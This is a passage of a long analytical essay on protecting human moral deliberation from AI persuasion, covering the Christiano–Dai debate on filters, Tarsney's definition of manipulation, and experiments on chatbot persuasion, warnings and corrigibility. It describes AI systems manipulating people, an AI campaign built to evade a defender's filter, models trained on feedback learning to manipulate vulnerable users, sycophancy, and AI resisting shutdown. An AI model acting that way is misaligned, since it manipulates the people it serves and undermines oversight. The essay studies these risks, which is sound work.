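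Christiano recognised this as a way to express Dai's concern. He thought the difficulty could arise only when the right conclusion depended on something that other people knew but Alice and her AI didn't, or when her AI had reason to defer to a process that included other people. These conditions would rule out the difficulty for many practical questions, which a capable AI could investigate for itself, but for fewer moral ones. The planter's son needed to hear from people who had been enslaved, and a filter that had read only planters' writing would have been no better informed than he was.

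### Errors that nobody can spot

Dai asked Christiano to imagine an attack disguised as friendship. Dai would tell his AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopted some religion, ideology or moral theory and began spreading it to his friends. The AI would avoid anything likely to alert Christiano's filter. The conversation would resemble an ordinary one about ethics, and it might well contain a false philosophical claim that neither Christiano nor his AI could recognise as false.

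An engineer can check an argument that a bridge will hold by testing a model of the bridge. No similar test shows whether it is wrong to create a copy of someone's mind and then delete it. Dai therefore thought that a filter could not separate correct arguments from merely persuasive ones until there had been a great deal of progress in metaphilosophy. Even a defender as skilled as the attacker would face this difficulty, because the attacker only needs to know whether Christiano will accept the conclusion, while the defender also needs to know whether he should accept it.

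Dai tried to work out how a filter might work without that knowledge. Christiano's AI could model what Dai would naturally say and treat anything far outside that model as a sign that someone else's AI had corrupted him. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Dai reached an unexpected view by himself and wanted to discuss it, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it would make Christiano's AI more suspicious and increase his risk of being blocked, and he might decide to say nothing. Moral progress would then depend on which changes of mind the filters predicted and let through. In 1840s Virginia, a filter built from the usual opinions of planters' sons would have flagged this one once he had formed views worth hearing.

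A bad filter could also prevent people from repairing it. Suppose Dai finds a flaw in the model and writes to Christiano with a correction. The filter may block the message, because an attacker would also ask Christiano to change his defences. If everyone's filter does the same, people can no longer work together to improve them, and an early mistake may become permanent.

Christiano replied that his AI would consider what a message was likely to do to him and why that would be bad, rather than try to model the speaker. It would therefore not penalise Dai merely for saying something unexpected. This is an improvement when the AI can identify the bad effect. But Christiano agreed that, for a long campaign of plausible moral argument, his proposal would closely resemble the one Dai had described.

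Honest users may also misuse a filter. One reader of an essay on AI persuasion tools pointed out that a search engine could change people's opinions by choosing which sources to show them, and that they would hold the new opinions more firmly because they had done the research themselves. A filter that decides which of Bob's arguments Alice sees has the same power. The essay predicted that some people would use persuasion tools on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs, and such people, like Dai's zealot, could set their filters to do this.

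### Putting off moral argument

Christiano proposed screening with people's ordinary business in mind. His story was set in a short period of very fast technological change, and he hoped that people would postpone collective moral deliberation until it ended, which is a kind of decoupling. Until then, Alice would tell her AI not to treat messages from untrusted people as evidence about what is good. If she wanted to make moral progress during that period, she would rely on carefully chosen sources.

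He saw two ways this could fail. People might go on arguing online and tell their AI not to protect them from the results, or they might stop but be unable to trust one another again. The first worried him more, and it does seem hard to avoid, because fast technological change would constantly raise new moral questions and the people who cared most about them would be the least willing to wait.

Postponement helps people reach the long reflection with their values intact, but it does not protect the reflection itself, which would consist largely of the conversations that Dai thought filters could not handle. By then, people might have made progress in metaphilosophy, or at least have more time to notice a slow campaign of manipulation. Christiano did not consider the problem especially hard in principle, but he thought it might still be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

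### Tarsney's standard

Any filter needs a definition of manipulation. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney offers one that experimenters could try to apply. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant public information and has had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the choice. He defines deception in the same way, with beliefs in place of choices.

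Suppose Alice thinks a new drug has a 30% chance of working but would put it at 60% under semi-ideal conditions. A message that lowers her estimate to 20% is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 95%, because her estimate is then 35 points away from 60% instead of 30.

Tarsney's definition ignores the speaker's intentions, so nobody has to decide whether an AI system has any. It also covers true statements, such as an advertisement that mentions a car's safety award but omits a rival's award from a more credible organisation. The definition leaves the final judgement to the recipient. Tarsney did not want AI to steer people towards whatever its developers considered true or good, for example by concealing a vaccine's side effects so that people would correctly conclude that vaccines are safe. For the same reason, he does not require the recipient to reason perfectly. Researchers can give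 people information and time and then ask what they think, but they can't observe what those people would think if they were perfectly rational.

Intentions matter if manipulation means influence chosen without regard to good reasoning. If Bob flatters Alice into a choice she would have endorsed anyway, he has manipulated her under that definition but not under Tarsney's. Tarsney's definition would be easier for a filter to apply, because it doesn't depend on what Bob was thinking.

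Moral questions are harder for Tarsney's test. If someone had given every Virginia planter in 1840 the public record on slavery and a month to consider it, many would probably still have endorsed slavery. A letter that persuaded one of those planters to free the people he enslaved would then count as manipulative. Tarsney could answer that a month is too short for such a hard question. That may be true, but if some moral questions take centuries, no experiment can show what people would endorse at the end.

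Direct measurement is laborious even for ordinary questions. Researchers would have to compare people's beliefs at the start, after reading an AI system's output, and after studying the question properly. Tarsney estimated that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model, and companies and political campaigns can cheaply produce new variants. He therefore proposed defensive AI systems that check AI-written statements and add the context readers need. Developers could collect a limited number of cases in which people had investigated a question at length, then reward the defensive system for notes that moved other readers towards the conclusions those people had reached. The systems could also track which models and organisations regularly misled people.

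Governments might require these notes on all AI-written content, or charities might offer them through a browser plug-in. Whoever trained a compulsory system would influence what everyone read. Tarsney would accept one only with very strong assurances of political neutrality, such as training it on feedback from a random sample of the population.

He also proposed three rules that he called "extreme transparency". AI-written content would have to come with the name of the exact model that produced it, the prompt, and the full unedited output. These rules would help Alice's AI with the problem of the five drafts. If Bob's prompt told his AI to win her over, her AI could read that instruction instead of inferring it from 20 messages. But Bob could write an innocent prompt, ask for five drafts separately and choose among them himself, so the rules would also have to cover the drafts he discarded.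 He could also use a model that nobody monitored. Tarsney acknowledged that the rules would be much harder to enforce once powerful models were widely available.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Tarsney was more optimistic about defence than Christiano. He thought it was generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe with enough information and time than away from it. A liar has to keep new statements consistent with earlier ones, whereas true statements are already consistent. Great intelligence also does not make someone irresistible, since Einstein could not persuade the world to abolish nuclear weapons. A defensive system might therefore protect people from an AI more capable than itself.

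This is plausible for fraud, where the facts eventually come out, but less reassuring for ethics if nobody knows what people would conclude with enough information and time. Tarsney also recognised that a hostile AI might need to deceive people only once or twice. He suggested that developers test AI systems before release in thousands of simulated situations, such as a conversation with a corruptible general. They would erase each system's memory after every test and tell it as little as possible about the defensive system monitoring it.

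*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) uses computational complexity theory to help explain why work such as litigation has always needed so much skilled labour. If most of that labour goes into finding a persuasive message, a defender who only has to assess the finished message may have an easier task than the attacker who wrote it. But she may also have to find what it omits, which could take as much searching as the attacker did.

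*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) compared persuasive writing by people and by AI in six languages. Openly persuasive AI writing could be easier to detect than human writing, but subtle AI persuasion consistently made automatic detectors perform worse. This suggests that subtlety would help an attacker such as Bob evade screening, but it doesn't refute Christiano, whose claim was about attackers and defenders of equal ability.

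Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them, and tested it with 488 participants. It highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic and describes the hidden goal the tactic may serve. People who saw the warnings changed their beliefs much less in the direction the chatbot was pushing. However, the researchers had the chatbot write down before each reply which tactic it would use and why, and the interface based its warnings on this plan. The interface therefore did not have to detect manipulation itself, as it would with a real attacker, who would not supply a plan.

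The researchers had first tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their labels scored between 0.35 and 0.49 against each other, while an AI classifier's labels scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against theirs. The classifier did barely better than chance, and even people who had studied the tactics often disagreed about where they occurred. The experiment supports Tarsney's transparency rules more than it supports screening, because the warnings worked when the interface had access to the attacker's plan.

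In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) used a separate AI to read the conversation. It appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat and barks when it finds something suspicious. In a study with 150 people, a chatbot helped each participant plan a trip and prepare a presentation, and the researchers scripted manipulation into 10 of its 28 replies. The detector's results matched the script about 80% of the time. On average, it missed about one of the ten manipulative replies and flagged four or five of the other 18. About a third of the replies it flagged therefore had no scripted manipulation, and human checkers found very few of those manipulative.

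An unnecessary warning is only a small nuisance, and one version of the warnings made people less likely to follow the chatbot's manipulative suggestions. But a filter that blocked messages as often as this system issued warnings would block a lot of honest conversation. The manipulation was also fairly crude. In one reply, the chatbot described a favoured hotel warmly and its rival in a single flat sentence, and in another it claimed to remember the smell of bread. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept.

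*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studies how to predict changes in people's beliefs during manipulative conversations. It notes that earlier research mainly used simulations or debates, which are further from ordinary life. Christiano's defender would need to predict such changes in belief and also know which ones Alice would endorse.

Some screening could happen before a message is sent. *HRGuard* (2026) describes a gate that stops an assistant from drafting manipulative messages. In one example, a user wants to write to someone from a support group who has admitted to feeling lonely, and the gate replaces the assistant's warm draft with a refusal. In another, the gate allows the assistant to help a user whose contact treats ordinary independence as betrayal. With such a gate, the recipient doesn't have to detect the manipulation, but a manipulative sender can avoid the gate by using an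 assistant without one.

Alice's AI may become a target too. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tests assistants that read and answer messages for their owners while other people try to trick the assistants. The assistants can look up their owners' passwords, bank cards and identity documents. Bob may not need to persuade Alice of anything if he can fool an assistant with this access.

Warnings about manipulative chatbots have been tested on a small scale. Tarsney's defensive systems and the step in which Christiano's AI discounts a message are specified designs, but Christiano's wider arrangement of filters, deposits and postponed debate is closer to a stated principle. None of the tests tried the attack Dai described, a long and friendly conversation about ethics in which every message looks reasonable. To test a filter against it, researchers would need months of conversation and a way to tell afterwards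 which participants had been misled and which had learned something.

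## Experiments on AI persuasion and on protecting people from it

Researchers have measured how much chatbots can change people's opinions, and whether labels, warnings or corrections reduce the effect. Most experiments last a few minutes and concern political questions such as housing policy. A small experiment in Hong Kong studied moral judgement, which is closer to Dai's concern.

### Five minutes on a moral question

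In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people with an average age of 23. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated each one from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In half of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to shift the rating without saying so. In the other half, it talked about something unrelated, such as whether people prefer cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenarios again.

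The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned, the high ratings averaged 7.48 at first, 6.98 just after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 of them had given low ratings to any scenario the chatbot discussed, and those ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the scenarios the chatbot did not discuss averaged 5.58, 5.55 and 5.38 at the same three times.

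The chatbot argued high starting ratings down and low ones up, so regression to the mean could explain some of the change. Suppose Alice usually thinks the manager deserves about a 6, but gives him an 8 today because her own boss has annoyed her. Her next rating will probably be closer to 6 even if no one argues with her. If a chatbot argues for a lower rating in between, it will seem to have caused a drop that would probably have happened anyway.

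To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues divided the undiscussed scenarios into those whose ratings had started above 5 and those whose ratings had started below. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the session, whereas those of the discussed scenarios did, so regression is unlikely to explain the immediate change. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) also found little regression within a session. They selected people who rated their confidence in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100. Their confidence fell by 14.6 points when a chatbot argued against the theory, but by only 1.4 when the chatbot discussed something else.

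The two-week result is less secure. By then, ratings of the undiscussed scenarios that had started high had also fallen significantly, which partly closed the gap between them and the discussed scenarios. The ratings that the chatbot had pushed down fell by only another 0.17 after the session, and ratings of the undiscussed scenarios as a whole also fell by 0.17, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks. The chatbot also had no consistent lasting effect on the closely related question of how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

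The experiment had no group that discussed the scenarios with a neutral partner, and five minutes of thinking about a manager's motives might soften a harsh rating even if nobody argued for leniency. The chatbot was also instructed to raise relevant considerations, such as foreseeable harm or the pressure on the wrongdoer, and someone who moves from 8 to 7 after hearing them may be thinking better. Tarsney's test depends on whether the new rating is closer to the one the person would give with enough information and time, which the experiment did not measure.

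The chatbot almost always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it could make a moderate person extreme. A political experiment suggests that this may be harder than making someone more moderate. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but attempts to make them more confident had no detectable effect.

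### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political.

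AI raised agreement by about 13 points. Ordinary people raised it by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, had been paid for about eight hours of research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching did not significantly improve their results.

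AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can say. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

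This suggests a safeguard that does not require defining manipulation. Alice's AI could limit how much she reads from Bob in a day. The limit would give her time to check his claims, but it would not make him harmless, since the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater. The limit would also delay an honest correspondent with a lot of evidence to show her.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

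Most of the change in political opinion faded. The researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, and 2,782 answered. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Earlier election and policy experiments followed people for a shorter time. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States.

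Persuasiveness also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. If two people use AI to try to persuade each other, the one with the more persuasive model may therefore have an advantage unrelated to who is right.

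### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the slow campaign that Dai imagined. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

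Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Secrecy probably doesn't explain the difference. The chatbot in Hong Kong also hid its aim. In an experiment on disclosure, another chatbot that hid its aim moved British participants' opinions by almost 13 points in a short conversation. The effect halved when the researchers told participants the chatbot's aim. Hiding the aim therefore helps a persuader if the conversation is about the right subject.

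The more likely explanation is that the hidden chatbot had few chances to argue its position. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. In an experiment with an open conversation, people receive the message because they are paid to sit through the argument. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may hardly mention economic policy in eight weeks, and when she does, the chatbot can't respond with 37 claims without making its purpose obvious. The open conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade.

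Getting voters to engage with a message is a serious obstacle for political campaigns. One American firm told reporters that it had sent over 3 million AI-powered texts to voters during the 2026 midterm campaign and that these led to over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. That is a little more than one conversation per hundred texts, so even if each conversation moved a voter by 13 points, the average effect would be about 0.15 points per text. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to the real world, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla think that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy for this reason.

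That is reassuring about elections, but much less so about long-run deliberation. People who spend years working out what is right will talk about it often and at length, and many of them will want AI to help. They will resemble the people in the open conversation much more than someone asking for a recipe.

A chatbot can also influence people while using few obvious tricks. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations of at least five exchanges about policy, money or health. According to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to manipulate people. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, it used them in 8.8%, yet some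 participants' beliefs still shifted. How often the model attempted manipulation did not reliably predict how much effect it had. A filter that only counted such tactics could therefore miss much of the influence it was meant to stop.

### Labels and warnings

Labelling chatbots as AI is the protection closest to general use. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of label on 1,500 British adults, each of whom had a short conversation about one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with one. The label gave people little new information, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot.

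Labels on written messages have done no better. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies. Some were told the author was AI, some were told it was a human expert, and others saw no label. Support for the policies moved by nearly 10 points in all three groups, although over 90% of those who saw a label believed it. A label might even make people less wary. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to the other side of a political argument when they thought the message came from AI. That could improve a discussion, but Bob could also exploit it.

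Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do works better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave another group the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. This reduced the shift to 6.3 points. The result gives some support to Tarsney's proposal to publish the prompt with every AI-written message. But the researchers wrote the disclosure themselves and acknowledge that a real campaign could give a misleading one.

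A general warning can have a similar effect without revealing any instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The participants then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by about 48%. Also telling them which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce their trust in AI as a whole.

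As in Hong Kong, people's starting opinions usually determined which way the chatbot argued. This matters less here because the researchers randomly chose who saw the warning, so regression to the mean should affect both groups equally. If some of the opinion change in the unwarned group was regression, which a warning can't prevent, the warning must have removed more than 48% of the real persuasion.

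Two other experiments found no such protection. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand told some believers in conspiracy theories that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, but the data make it unlikely that the warning halved the chatbot's influence, as a warning had in politics.

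In the other experiment, which Teng and colleagues cite, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked about 2,500 people to write about issues such as the death penalty using a biased AI writing assistant. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the participants' views moved towards the AI's position, and moved further than when similar suggestions appeared as static text. Telling them about the bias did not help, whether before or after they wrote. A possible reason is that people who have just written an essay think of its arguments as their own, and so may no longer treat them as someone else's attempt to persuade them.

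Warnings might make people suspicious of one-sided political argument while leaving them open to solid evidence. The conspiracy experiment fits this explanation, because the chatbot relied heavily on evidence. When its instructions ruled out facts and reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. But the experiments also differed in their topics, participants and wording. To test whether warnings are selective, researchers would have to give people good and bad arguments on the same question and see whether a warning weakened only the bad ones.

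Otherwise, a warning may slow moral progress as much as manipulation does. Before the planter's son read a letter from someone who had escaped slavery, a note could have truthfully warned him that the writer wanted to persuade him and had chosen which events to describe. If the note had halved the letter's effect, he would have needed about twice as many letters to change his mind.

How long a warning protects people is also unknown. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Orchinik and Rand, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand all measured opinions in the same session as the warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that disclosures would become somewhat less effective as people got used to them, which would be a serious problem for any safeguard meant to last for decades.

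### Inoculation and counter-argument

Inoculation goes further than a warning by teaching people to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it, often with a weakened example to practise on. For instance, a lesson might show people an advertisement that frightens parents about a rare disease, then ask them to find the same technique in a political speech. There is little evidence that inoculation protects people from a persuasive chatbot. Orchinik and Rand's warning was fairly close to inoculation because it explained that a chatbot may select its evidence, but it gave people nothing to practise on. And if AI persuades mainly by making many claims, it is hard to say which technique a lesson should teach.

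Fact-checking has better support, at least for factual questions. Researchers tested a chatbot called DebunkBot on 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about either the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. They compared a conversation with the chatbot to a sheet of 15 sourced facts and to an unrelated chat. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot could counter these beliefs within days of the event, when investigators still knew little. One conversation may also have made people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about later events, which is the aim of inoculation.

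In *Just the Facts*, a single corrective message written for the individual reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. This makes Tarsney's idea of attaching notes to AI-written content more plausible, since a good note might have most of the effect of a conversation.

A second AI could also rebut a misleading case after someone has heard it. The closest test is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People the AI argued into the theory found it more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than people it argued out of the theory.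 Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

These results mostly count against Tarsney's hope that it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe with enough information than away from it, because the truth had no consistent advantage in average belief. Other findings gave his hope some support. Arguments against the conspiracy theories produced more of the very large changes of mind than arguments for them did. They also greatly improved the mock social media posts that people wrote, while arguments for the theories had little effect on the posts. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model almost always refused to promote them.

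Correction worked in these experiments partly because the researchers knew which conversations had been misleading. If Alice has been talking to Bob about whether it is wrong to eat fish, nobody knows which way to correct her. Her AI could argue against whatever she last heard without taking a view on the answer. But if Bob has moved her from 50 to 62 and her AI is equally persuasive, it will move her back to 50 whether Bob's argument was good or bad. Counter-argument helps her learn only if better arguments tend to remain more persuasive after being challenged, and the experiments on conspiracy theories only partly support that, even on questions of fact.

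### From weeks to decades

Whether AI persuasion could corrupt deliberation over decades depends heavily on whether small effects accumulate. If a hidden campaign moved Alice's opinion by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, as in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, and none of the effect faded, her opinion would move by 2.2 standard deviations in ten years, or about 65 such periods. If she began with an average opinion, she would end up further in that direction than almost 99% of people had been at the start.

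Now suppose that she keeps only a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift from one period to the next. The total then levels off at

0.034 / (1 − r).

Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 15% of AI's effect remained after a typical gap of ten months. If it faded at a steady rate, people kept roughly 70% of the remaining effect over each eight weeks (*r* = 0.7). At that value, the shift levels off at about 0.11 standard deviations, however many decades the campaign lasts. The same eight-week result could therefore mean a nuisance or a disaster, depending on *r*. Experiments so far suggest a nuisance, because persuasive effects generally fade, but those that measured fading for months each followed a single topic after one or a few conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

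How much a persuasive effect fades also depends on what people read and whom they talk to after the conversation. Participants went back to their usual newspapers and to friends and colleagues who had not talked to the same chatbot. If everyone Alice knows is hearing similar arguments from similar systems, much of what would normally return her to her earlier view is gone.

Changing one opinion is also different from changing how someone judges opinions in general. A person can lose 13 points of confidence in a housing policy and still weigh evidence as well as before. Dai worried about changes in the standards people use to judge arguments, as when they start to judge an argument by who made it. If a chatbot gradually taught Alice to distrust anyone who disagreed with her, a survey about housing might show no change even though she had become much less likely to correct later mistakes.

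Most of the experiments count any movement in the chatbot's direction as persuasion, whatever caused it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A 13-point shift could result from both. This is less of a problem in the conspiracy experiments, because researchers can often establish whether a theory is false, but questions about how to treat animals or digital minds have no agreed answer to check against. A better experiment on values would give people weeks to study a question from every side after the chatbot had tried to influence them, and then measure which of their changes of mind lasted. Even that would measure their views only after weeks, whereas long-run deliberation could take centuries.

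Tests on current models can't show the upper limit of how persuasive a superintelligent AI could be. AI already beats champion debaters in text, so it is less reassuring than it used to be that no human has ever been irresistibly persuasive. Protections may improve along with the models, but a warning that halves the influence of today's chatbots could do much less against a system that had studied how people respond to warnings.

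Over several decades, new generations would also join the deliberation. Nearly every experiment measures influence by comparing a person's opinions before and after a conversation. A child who first hears about a moral question from an AI tutor has no earlier opinion to compare, and she may never feel that anyone changed her mind.

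## AI that defers to human judgement without shaping it

An AI tutor could change a child's views even if nobody intended it to. Screening and warnings mostly guard against outsiders, but people who deliberate for decades will probably rely on their own AI systems for much of what they learn. Those systems should leave the final judgement to people and avoid shaping it beforehand.

Corrigible AI lets people understand, correct and redirect it, and does not manipulate them into leaving it alone. The idea began with the problem of switching an AI off. An AI with almost any goal would achieve less if it were switched off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. In 2015 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and colleagues listed the requirements for a solution. The AI should shut down when asked, neither block the switch nor press it itself, build only successors that also shut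 down when asked, and otherwise get on with its task.

### Christiano's broader version

In his 2017 post *Corrigibility*, Christiano used the word much more broadly. He wanted AI that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about the AI's behaviour, make better decisions, clarify his preferences, and acquire resources and stay in control of them. Of these, clarifying preferences matters most to long-run deliberation, but it is also where help is hardest to distinguish from influence.

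Christiano hoped to achieve this by building AI that acts on what its user wants in the short term. Most people want an off button that works and don't want their AI to lie to them. He thought an AI could learn these preferences long before it accurately understood everything else people valued. He also argued that recognising a misleading plan is fairly easy compared with devising one, so an AI clever enough to deceive its user should be able to predict that the user would object.

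Christiano claimed that a corrigible AI would tend to become more corrigible over time. Suppose Alice's AI has a slightly wrong idea of what she wants and is designing its successor. An AI that pursued its own goals would give them to the successor, and the mistake would persist or grow. A corrigible AI can work out that Alice would rather have the mistake fixed, so it builds a successor that understands her better. On this view, designers would only have to make the first AI close enough to corrigible. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble to either side leads back to the middle, instead of along a balance beam.

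He didn't expect this to work for an AI that had its own theory of Alice's long-term values and deferred to her only to serve them, because a small error in the theory would give it a reason to resist her. He also conceded that an AI that has to learn corrigibility might not be corrigible in unexpected situations.

This safeguard depends on Alice's judgement staying fixed while the AI learns about it. Suppose her view on some moral question is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and her AI estimates it at 60. They talk once a year, and the AI corrects half of its error each time. Its estimate falls to 55, then 52.5, and approaches 50. Now suppose each conversation also moves Alice a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate. After one year the AI is at 55 and Alice is at 52.5, and they eventually agree at about 53.3. A third of the original gap has closed because Alice moved. They also reach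 agreement sooner than if her view had stayed fixed, so anyone who checked only whether the AI's estimate matched her opinion would conclude that this AI was the better learner.

### An adviser that learns from approval

Alice's AI influenced her by accident, but training can also reward influence. Suppose 100 people ask an AI whether they are doing enough for their ageing parents. Honest advice describes what parents in that situation tend to need, including things their children would rather not hear, and 60 people approve of it. Slanted advice focuses on parents who enjoy their independence. Every sentence may be true, but the advice changes people's minds about what they owe their parents, and 90 approve of it. If the developer rewards the AI for approval, it will learn to slant its advice. Even if the AI then defers completely to these people's decisions, it has already influenced them.

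Christiano's point about predicting objections offers limited protection here. It applies best to an AI that considers a plan because the plan is manipulative. Training on approval strengthens whatever phrasing people liked, which may involve no such plan.

AI companies have already met a mild form of this problem. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives the example of a developer who rewards an AI for responses that users approve of and discovers after release that it has become sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for being sycophantic in April 2025. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

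An obvious repair is to score advice by the views people held before they received it, but this penalizes informative advice as well as slanted advice. By their earlier views, only 40 people would have approved of the slanted advice, while 60 would still have approved of the honest advice, so the honest advice wins. Better advice than either might tell people something they didn't know, such as that a parent's muddled bills can be an early sign of dementia. After thinking it over, 90 people approve of this advice, but only 40 would have approved beforehand. The rule scores it the same as the slanted advice because it penalizes any approval that depends on a change of mind, whatever caused the change. It would also give a low score to every letter that helped the planter's son turn against slavery.

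### Removing the reward for changing people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed this kind of scoring into a method that they could test. Recommender systems choose which videos or posts appear in someone's feed. A system trained to keep people engaged over a long period has a reason to make their tastes easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues first train a model on records of what people saw and chose, and use it to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences before anyone releases it. They then train the recommender to maximise a sum of three scores:

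engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences.

"Natural" preferences are the ones people would have developed if the system had shown them items at random. The designer can weight the scores differently, but the experiments weighted them equally. Suppose people's views about their parents would have stayed the same without advice. Honest advice then scores 60 + 60 + 60 = 180, and slanted advice scores 90 + 40 + 40 = 170. If the sum included only the current and initial views, slanted advice would have scored higher, 130 to 120, so the method depends on giving people's unchanged views enough weight.

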